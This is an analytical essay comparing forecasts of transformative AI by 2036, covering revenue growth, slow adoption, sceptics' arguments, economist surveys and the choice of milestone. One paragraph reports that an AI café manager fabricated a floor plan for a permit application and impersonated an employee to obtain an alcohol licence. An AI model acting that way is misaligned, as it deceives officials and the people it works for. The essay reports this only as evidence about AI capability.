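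Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, is one of the best-known forecasters with long timelines. In an earlier dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, his median for when AI could automate 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. In April 2025 he expected full automation of remote work, a similar event, in about 20 years, with about a 30% chance of it within ten. Treating 20 years as his median, linear interpolation gives about 33% by the end of 2036.

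Erdil estimated that fully automating remote work would bring in about $20 trillion a year. He started with jobs that people can do from home, which account for about 46% of American wages, or $7.4 trillion a year, and scaled this up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs in poorer countries. NVIDIA's revenue would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. He thought the growth rate would most plausibly fall by around 30% with each doubling of revenue.

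Revenue has since grown much faster than a cautious forecaster would have expected. According to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning over $50 billion a year by July 2026, and their combined revenue had grown at an annualized rate of eightfold over the previous six months, doubling every four months. Growing from $50 billion to $20 trillion would take 8.6 doublings.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Revenue reaches $20 trillion a year |
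|---|---|
| None | 2029 |
| 20% | 2034 |
| 30% | 2042 |

Erdil's long timeline still holds despite the revenue boom if growth slows as he expected, but a slightly gentler slowdown moves the date from 2042 to 2034. Six months of unusually fast growth is too little evidence to tell which slowdown to expect. Erdil also preferred NVIDIA's revenues to these because they include sales to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories.

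Erdil also doubted that AI could greatly accelerate its own development without much more computing power for experiments. He gave only about a 10% chance that the next decade would include a period of at least a few months in which algorithms improved ten times faster while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is evidence of a feedback effect but far short of a tenfold increase.

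He also expected AI to lose much of its cost advantage on harder work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. He reasoned that automating all remote work would at first take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who now do it. He calculated that in 20 years, at current rates of improvement, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computation of all human brains. Redwood Research's 3% figure is evidence against this advantage shrinking in software, but not necessarily in work that involves video, long documents and many separate steps.

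*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median for a slower milestone, annual US economic growth above 5%, as about 30 to 35 years or more. If the yearly chance were constant, that would imply a probability of about 20% over ten years. But the yearly chance probably rises over time because companies must adopt the technology before it can speed up growth, so his probability for the mid-2030s could well be below ten percent. His estimates would then be above ten percent for remote work and below it for growth, which is consistent.

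### Slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most influential argument for slow effects in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades even if AI methods improve quickly. Companies first have to find uses for a method, turn it into reliable products and reorganise work around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. Safety rules slow adoption further in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine.

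The essay doesn't give a probability for the mid-2030s, so it can't by itself support a figure below ten percent. It is more useful as an argument about one input to a forecast, the time between a capable system and a transformed economy.

In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that delay. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He keeps some probability for dates after 2045 partly because Narayanan and Kapoor take them seriously. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing at least half of those jobs within three years of becoming able to, and a 50% chance that it will within ten.

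Combining these figures takes a little arithmetic. If AI becomes capable by the end of 2027, nine years remain for adoption before the end of 2036, and his figures imply about a 46% chance that this is long enough. If it becomes capable between 2028 and 2034, the average chance is about 34%:

0.25 × 46% + 0.25 × 34% = 20%

The calculation assumes that the delay doesn't depend on when the AI arrives. Under that assumption, slow adoption reduces Alexander's probability for 2036 from about 55% to 20%, which is still above ten percent.

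Alexander bases his estimate of adoption time partly on personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs. He halved this because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did, and because AI may do much of the installation and training itself. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer delay. Someone who uses the same dates but thinks adoption will take as long as it did for computers, even with capable AI helping, could reach a probability below ten percent.

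### "Essentially no chance" by 2032

Yarrow Bouchard, the critic of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gave much lower probabilities. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, October 2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at essentially zero. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) put it at well under 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2032, and then at well under 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034.

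Bouchard's main reason is that AI learns extremely slowly. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game StarCraft II, practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top level. Human professionals need only 23 years, even on a very generous estimate of their practice time, so they learn more than 2,500 times faster. Human opponents can also adapt to a new strategy within a few games. Bouchard defines general intelligence partly as the ability to learn quickly, so a system that did every job but needed vast amounts of practice would not count as generally intelligent.

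The comparison is fair, but slow learning matters less when an AI can fit a great deal of practice into a short time. AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice took weeks on many computers, and a skill learned by one copy can be transferred to every other copy. Bouchard answers that nobody can run psychotherapy sessions or secret business negotiations millions of times, and that recordings of them are scarce. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do every human job, but it is a much smaller obstacle to automating AI research, where computers can run and score many of the experiments.

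Bouchard also thinks researchers can't overcome slow learning by using more computation. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that repeating the scale-up of reinforcement learning that companies have already done would take five times the electricity the world generates. But companies have other ways to improve their models. Wiblin thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a jump in ability mainly because it was a much larger model trained from scratch, reportedly about five times the size of its predecessors. He expects similar jumps every year or two as companies get more chips.

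The claim about novelty was the easiest to test, and it has since proved false. In November 2025 Bouchard wrote that language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, despite having read nearly everything and answered billions of questions. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart.

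Wiblin wasn't sure how significant this result was. The model worked through the possible approaches one by one, and everything it used was already in the mathematical literature. But it used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics that few specialists in the problem would have known, and a mathematician who had started on the same approach gave up because it was so laborious. In July, Wiblin was somewhat surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem two months later.

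*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six obstacles that it says more scaling can't remove: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It also says language models have made no progress on any of them. That is hard to reconcile with AI agents that now finish long software projects, which takes planning and a fair amount of reliability. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, an influential sceptic, said in October 2025 that it would take a decade to make agents work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

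As Wiblin points out, agents became useful without any visible breakthrough in continual learning, because models became less likely to fail at each step. That should make forecasters wary of arguments that a particular missing ability rules out further progress. After seeing how AI performed on large software tasks, Redwood Research raised its probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to slightly below 30%.

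Even if all of Bouchard's technical points were right, they would not justify Bouchard's 99.98% confidence that AGI won't arrive within nine years. Bouchard argues that nobody knows when researchers will work out how to make AI learn from video, and doesn't object to people saying they have no idea when AGI will arrive. That much uncertainty is inconsistent with 99.98% confidence. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant, that figure would imply a median about 30,000 years away.

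Davidson's lowest base-rate estimate was 1% by 2036. Lowering that to Bouchard's 0.02% would take evidence about 50 times as likely if AGI is not coming by then as if it is. Bouchard offers no such calculation. He writes that his best guess for 2032, after really thinking about it, might be below even 1 in 10,000, and that he gave a higher figure only to stay closer to other people's forecasts. His figure is therefore based on confidence without a method, although his argument about scarce data deserves an answer.

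### Driverless cars

Both low forecasts cite driverless cars as a cautionary example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions of when such cars would arrive, going back to 1940. By 2023, 27 had proved too optimistic and the other four were not yet due. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed the delays to the many rare situations on the road and the difficulty of learning by trial and error, since a car can't crash millions of times the way a program can lose millions of chess games. They were unsure whether AI drivers would match people in cost and quality even by 2043.

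Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells rides in driverless cars in several American cities. It operates only in selected areas, and its staff can help the cars remotely. The forecasts were wrong by years or decades, but the technology arrived for a limited version of the job. The episode is a good reason to add several years to estimates of when an impressive demonstration will become a dependable product, especially for physical work. It gives little reason to expect a similar delay in AI research, where mistakes do little harm and failed experiments can be rerun.

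### Work that is hard to check

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher in the US government, wrote in March 2026 that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators against transformative AI coming soon. Wiblin, who quotes the remark, agrees, but thinks much longer timelines are still possible because AI is weak at messy work. Such work has unclear goals and results that may take months to appear, so companies can't easily train AI on it by rewarding success.

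The best evidence comes from businesses run by AI. The company Andon Labs let AI systems run a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an employee while trying to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Many new cafés run by people also lose money, so the strange decisions are more informative than the losses.

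Less realistic tests show a similar gap. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models now finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. On a new test of month-long office projects, the leading model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. But on short, clearly specified professional tasks, AI graders preferred the human's answer to the leading model's less than 5% of the time.

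AI is clearly improving at messy work, but Wiblin knows of no measure that shows whether its performance on such work is catching up with its performance on tidier tasks. As with METR's time horizons, a constant gap would only mean a delay. But if the gap is widening, a forecaster could accept every result in mathematics and software and still expect little transformation by 2036.

Wiblin gives four reasons why timelines could still be long:

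- AI may need a very broad range of skills before it can automate its own development.
- Some crucial ability, such as learning from few examples or original insight, may be mostly missing and hard to train.
- Training on tasks with checkable answers may do little for other kinds of work.
- Automated research may speed up progress only slightly because computing power is scarce.

He adds that by 2030 the AI industry will use so large a share of the world's chips that it can't keep growing by taking them from other uses.

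A sceptic could turn these four obstacles into a forecast. If each has a 45% chance of delaying transformative AI past 2036, and they are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.55^4, or 9%. But this has the same problem as the ten conditions, because the second and third obstacles overlap heavily. If those two are really one obstacle, the result is 0.55^3, or 17%. To get back below ten percent, the sceptic would need to give each of the three a 54% chance of causing the delay.

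Giving each obstacle about even odds is not extreme, and this version leaves far more room for surprise than a forecast of 0.4% or 0.02%. It assumes that AI is certain to transform the world by 2036 if none of the three obstacles stops it, so a forecaster who also expects slow adoption or regulation could get below ten percent with lower odds on each obstacle. Wiblin doesn't assign any such probabilities himself. In July he considered fully automated AI research plausible by 2028, but also saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

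## How the choice of milestone changes the probability

Forecasters often give different probabilities because they are forecasting different events. The choice of event can make a large difference even when the same people are forecasting for the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave forecasts for 2040 on three successive levels of Nate Silver's scale of technological impact. On average, they gave a 70% chance that AI's impact will be at least comparable to electricity's, a 35% chance that it will be at least comparable to agriculture's, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to that of the rise of humans.

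### The milestones in order

The events that forecasters use can be arranged roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | What it requires | Must it be true if the next milestone is? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coding | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Almost certainly, since coding is cognitive work |
| Expert-level cognitive work | AI matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No, because most jobs don't need a top expert |
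| Affordable replacement of most labour | AI can do most paid work for no more than a worker costs | Yes |
| Full automation, including physical work | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | No, because growth could rise without it |
| Growth above 15% a year | World output doubles in about five years | Yes |
| Growth above 30% a year | World output doubles in under three years | – |

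If a harder milestone logically requires an easier one, a consistent forecaster can't give the harder one a higher probability by the same date. For example, full automation covers every task, so it requires expert-level cognitive work.

Each step up the list of milestones is an empirical guess. An AI that matches the best experts could cost far more than they do, and when AI can do all office work cheaply, there may still be no robot good enough to wire a house. The order of the milestones is also partly a guess. In 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem while an AI manager was running a Stockholm café badly, but AI could instead have replaced clerks and drivers long before it matched leading mathematicians.

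Growth isn't strictly tied to the other milestones. If a disaster shrank the world economy by 23% and the economy recovered fully the next year, it would grow by 30% that year even if AI contributed nothing.

The ordering also applies only within one person's beliefs. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave roughly a 24% chance, adjusted for the years since, that machines able to do every task will arrive by 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only about 12–16% to a much easier milestone, AGI that does no physical work and may cost five times as much as a person. The harder milestone got the higher probability because the two groups contain different people who answered differently worded questions. A forecast may therefore reflect how sceptical or optimistic the group is, as well as how hard the milestone is.

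Some forecasters treat a capability as transformative without any test of its effects. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) projects that, at current rates of progress, AI will do more than 99% of AI research by 2035 and raise research output by a factor of 300 to 3,000, which METR considers clearly transformative. An economist might accept the projection and still question how much the rest of the economy would change.

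### What economists expect from rapid AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on that question in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts were paid $100 an hour.

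Respondents considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the work about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost, but it didn't need to have been adopted.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Fast improvements in areas such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
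| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | Better than every human freelancer |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

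The rapid scenario is close to full automation. It includes AI agents that run a publishing company and a film studio with the skill of highly competent chief executives, so economists who give it a 14% chance by 2030 are taking AI seriously. As in the institute's panel surveys, though, respondents forecast which description a group of experts would choose, and they saw that an earlier group had given rapid progress 22.3%.

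Respondents then forecast American economic growth, first overall and next assuming each scenario. The table gives their median forecasts for average yearly growth in 2045–2049.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Growth, overall forecast | Growth if progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid | Pooled chance of growth above 10% if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 5.0% |
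| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 5.6% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 7.4% |

The median economist expects the American economy to grow more slowly than its 1951–1973 average of about 4.1%, even 15 to 20 years after AI could do nearly everything. Under rapid progress, the economists' pooled probability of growth above 10% in 2025–2029 was 1.5%. Without assuming any scenario, their pooled probability for 2045–2049 was 0.9%, and the AI experts' was 1.4%.

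The economists' most common reason was that companies adopt new technology slowly and unevenly, as they did with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration. Some thought rapid AI progress could itself slow growth by causing unrest or putting huge numbers of people out of work. Their median forecast under rapid progress was that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050.

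### How far to trust the survey

These are among the lowest recent forecasts of explosive growth, and the respondents spent far longer on them than AI researchers spent on their surveys. But only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers for experience and location lowered the economists' growth forecast under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. The survey also displayed past growth prominently beside each question, which may have kept forecasts close to past rates.

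The estimated chances of growth above 10% are less reliable than the medians. Respondents gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's answers before pooling them. For someone who gave the economists' median answers, a bell curve makes growth above 30% practically impossible. But that person said only that growth had a 10% chance of exceeding 7%. They might assign most of that 10% to growth of 8%, or a fifth of it to growth above 30%, and the survey can't distinguish the two. The pooled figure for AI experts may be too low, since about a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10% or more under rapid progress.

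Karger and colleagues also tested whether people disagree mainly about AI or about economics. Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve. The researchers split the variance (the spread) of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

- 78.7% was each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
- 16.1% was disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario.
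- 4.9% was each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
- 0.3% was disagreement between economists about which scenario would happen.

Disagreement about the economic effects of AI was therefore roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about AI progress, and the pattern for 2050 was almost the same. Other results are consistent with this. When told to assume rapid progress, the economists who thought it more likely forecast slightly lower growth for 2030 than their colleagues did, 3.3% against 3.5%. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but the economists' overall growth forecast for 2030 was the same 2.5%.

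However, the result depends on economists expecting rapid progress to add so little to growth. If it adds less than one percentage point, even a large disagreement about its probability hardly changes the overall forecast. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which two forecasters expect growth of 6% and 8% under rapid progress, and 2.4% and 2% otherwise. There, the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance.

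The scenarios are also broad, so two people who assume rapid progress may picture AI systems with different capabilities. People who expect AI far beyond the rapid scenario were probably rare in the sample. Cunningham may therefore be right about the gap between economists and the most bullish people in the AI industry, even if he is wrong about the differences among economists.

### From capability to growth

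For TAI defined by growth, a forecaster can multiply two probabilities:

chance of growth-defined TAI by 2036 = chance that the capability arrives in time × chance that it then produces such growth by 2036

The calculation leaves out explosive growth from other causes, which is very unlikely. Three sets of inputs show how widely the answer can vary.

| Inputs | Capability in time | Such growth by 2036, if so | Result |
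|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' answers to both questions | 14% | 5% | 0.7% |
| AI Futures Project's high estimate, with the AI experts' view of growth | 65% | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| The same estimate, with a more optimistic view of growth | 65% | 25% | 16% |

The economists' inputs count only AI that arrives by 2030, but doubling the 14% to allow for later arrivals still gives a final probability of only 1.4%. The 65% comes from the AI Futures Project's November revision, which replaced its slower August forecasts and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match the best experts before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows it down. Epoch AI gives even odds of explosive growth by 2100, given AI that can replace human labour, and the 25% assumes that half of that probability falls before the end of 2036.

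The result in the second row is below ten percent even though it uses one of the most aggressive capability forecasts available. Setting the probability of the capability to 100% would raise the result only to 10.4%. The survey's growth figures are also too high for this purpose, because they refer to US growth above 10% in the late 2040s, while growth-defined TAI means world growth above 15% or 30% about ten years earlier.

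A forecaster who is certain of the capability has to put the second probability below 10% to keep the overall forecast under 10%. With a 65% chance of the capability, the limit is about 15%, and with a 30% chance it is about 33%.

The phrase "in time" matters because AI that arrives in 2035 has almost no chance to change the economy by 2036. A forecaster might give the capability a total probability of 80%, spread over three periods.

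| Capability arrives | Probability | Chance of explosive growth by 2036, if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 20% | 25% | 5.0% |
| 2029–2032 | 30% | 12% | 3.6% |
| 2033–2036 | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Total | 80% | – | 9.2% |

Moving ten percentage points from the last period to the first leaves the capability forecast for 2036 at 80% but raises the final result to 11.5%. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of advanced AI by 2036 and on how the economy would respond, yet one can arrive at a final probability above ten percent and the other below it.

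Setting the milestone at 15% growth rather than 30% also raises the probability, because the capability can arrive later and still meet the deadline. Suppose annual world economic growth is 3% when the capability arrives, and the growth rate then doubles every two years. It would pass 15% after about 4.6 years and 30% after about 6.6. To reach the threshold by the end of 2036, the capability would have to arrive by spring 2032 for 15% growth, but two years earlier, by spring 2030, for 30%.

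### Which milestone the 2021 claim should meet

People who favour a growth test argue that it is the clearest test, because statistical agencies publish output figures every year and nobody has to decide whether a machine is truly intelligent. Capability tests are easier to dispute, especially when the evidence is in company documents that outsiders can't read. Growth also has a good claim to be the original standard, since Cotra defined TAI by growth in the report Karnofsky relied on most.

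Supporters of this test can also answer the complaint about slow adoption by arguing that adoption is part of what Karnofsky was forecasting. He compared TAI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed how people lived and worked. If machines could do every job in 2036 but most people's lives were much the same, with no sign of that changing, it would be strange to say that such a transition had happened.

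The opposing argument is that growth also depends on things that have little to do with AI's power. A law requiring a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis would slow growth without making the AI any less capable. A growth test also misses some of the worst outcomes. Karnofsky's 2016 definition included AI-based weapons and surveillance powerful enough to drive a transition, and a war fought with such weapons would probably shrink the economy.

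Official statistics also leave out much of what people get from cheap or free software. In summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much American chatbot users would have to be paid, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median expert estimated about $450, far more than a typical subscription costs, and $1,500 by 2030 if progress is rapid. Some economists in the Chicago survey said that companies adopting AI first spend heavily on retraining and new ways of working, which the statistics don't count as investment, so productivity can look weak just before it rises.

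The measurement problem exists, but it is too small to hide explosive economic growth. Suppose 200 million Americans use AI, and its annual value to each of them rises from $5,400 in 2026 to $18,000 in 2030, as those answers imply. The total increase is about $2.5 trillion. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, counting all of it would add about two percentage points a year to growth, leaving it far below 15%.

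A better objection to the growth test is that the Industrial Revolution itself never brought world growth anywhere near 15% a year. A transition that lasts for decades can therefore be as large as the Industrial Revolution without meeting either growth threshold. Growth of 7% a year would make the world economy almost four times as large in 20 years, which most people would surely call transformative.

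Karnofsky's definition of TAI fits neither test exactly. He defined it by the size of the transition, so an impressive system that changes little doesn't count. But he set no growth rate, and Muehlhauser said the transition only has to be more or less locked in by the stated year. The fairest test is therefore whether, by the end of 2036, AI can do most of the work of science and technology, or something equally powerful, and has made a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution very hard to avoid. Growth above 15% would be excellent evidence of that, unless the world were recovering from a slump, but AI could meet the test without it.

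This test is harder to score than growth, and it gives a higher probability. A forecaster who gives the capability a 65% chance reaches ten percent if the capability has at least a 15% chance of locking in such a transition by 2036, even if the growth comes in the 2040s. A forecaster who gives the capability only a 25% chance needs the chance of lock-in to be 40%. The economists' survey gives some reason to doubt that the capability would lock in a transition, because their median growth forecast under rapid progress was still only 3.5% in the late 2040s, long after any adoption delays present in 2036 should have begun to fade.
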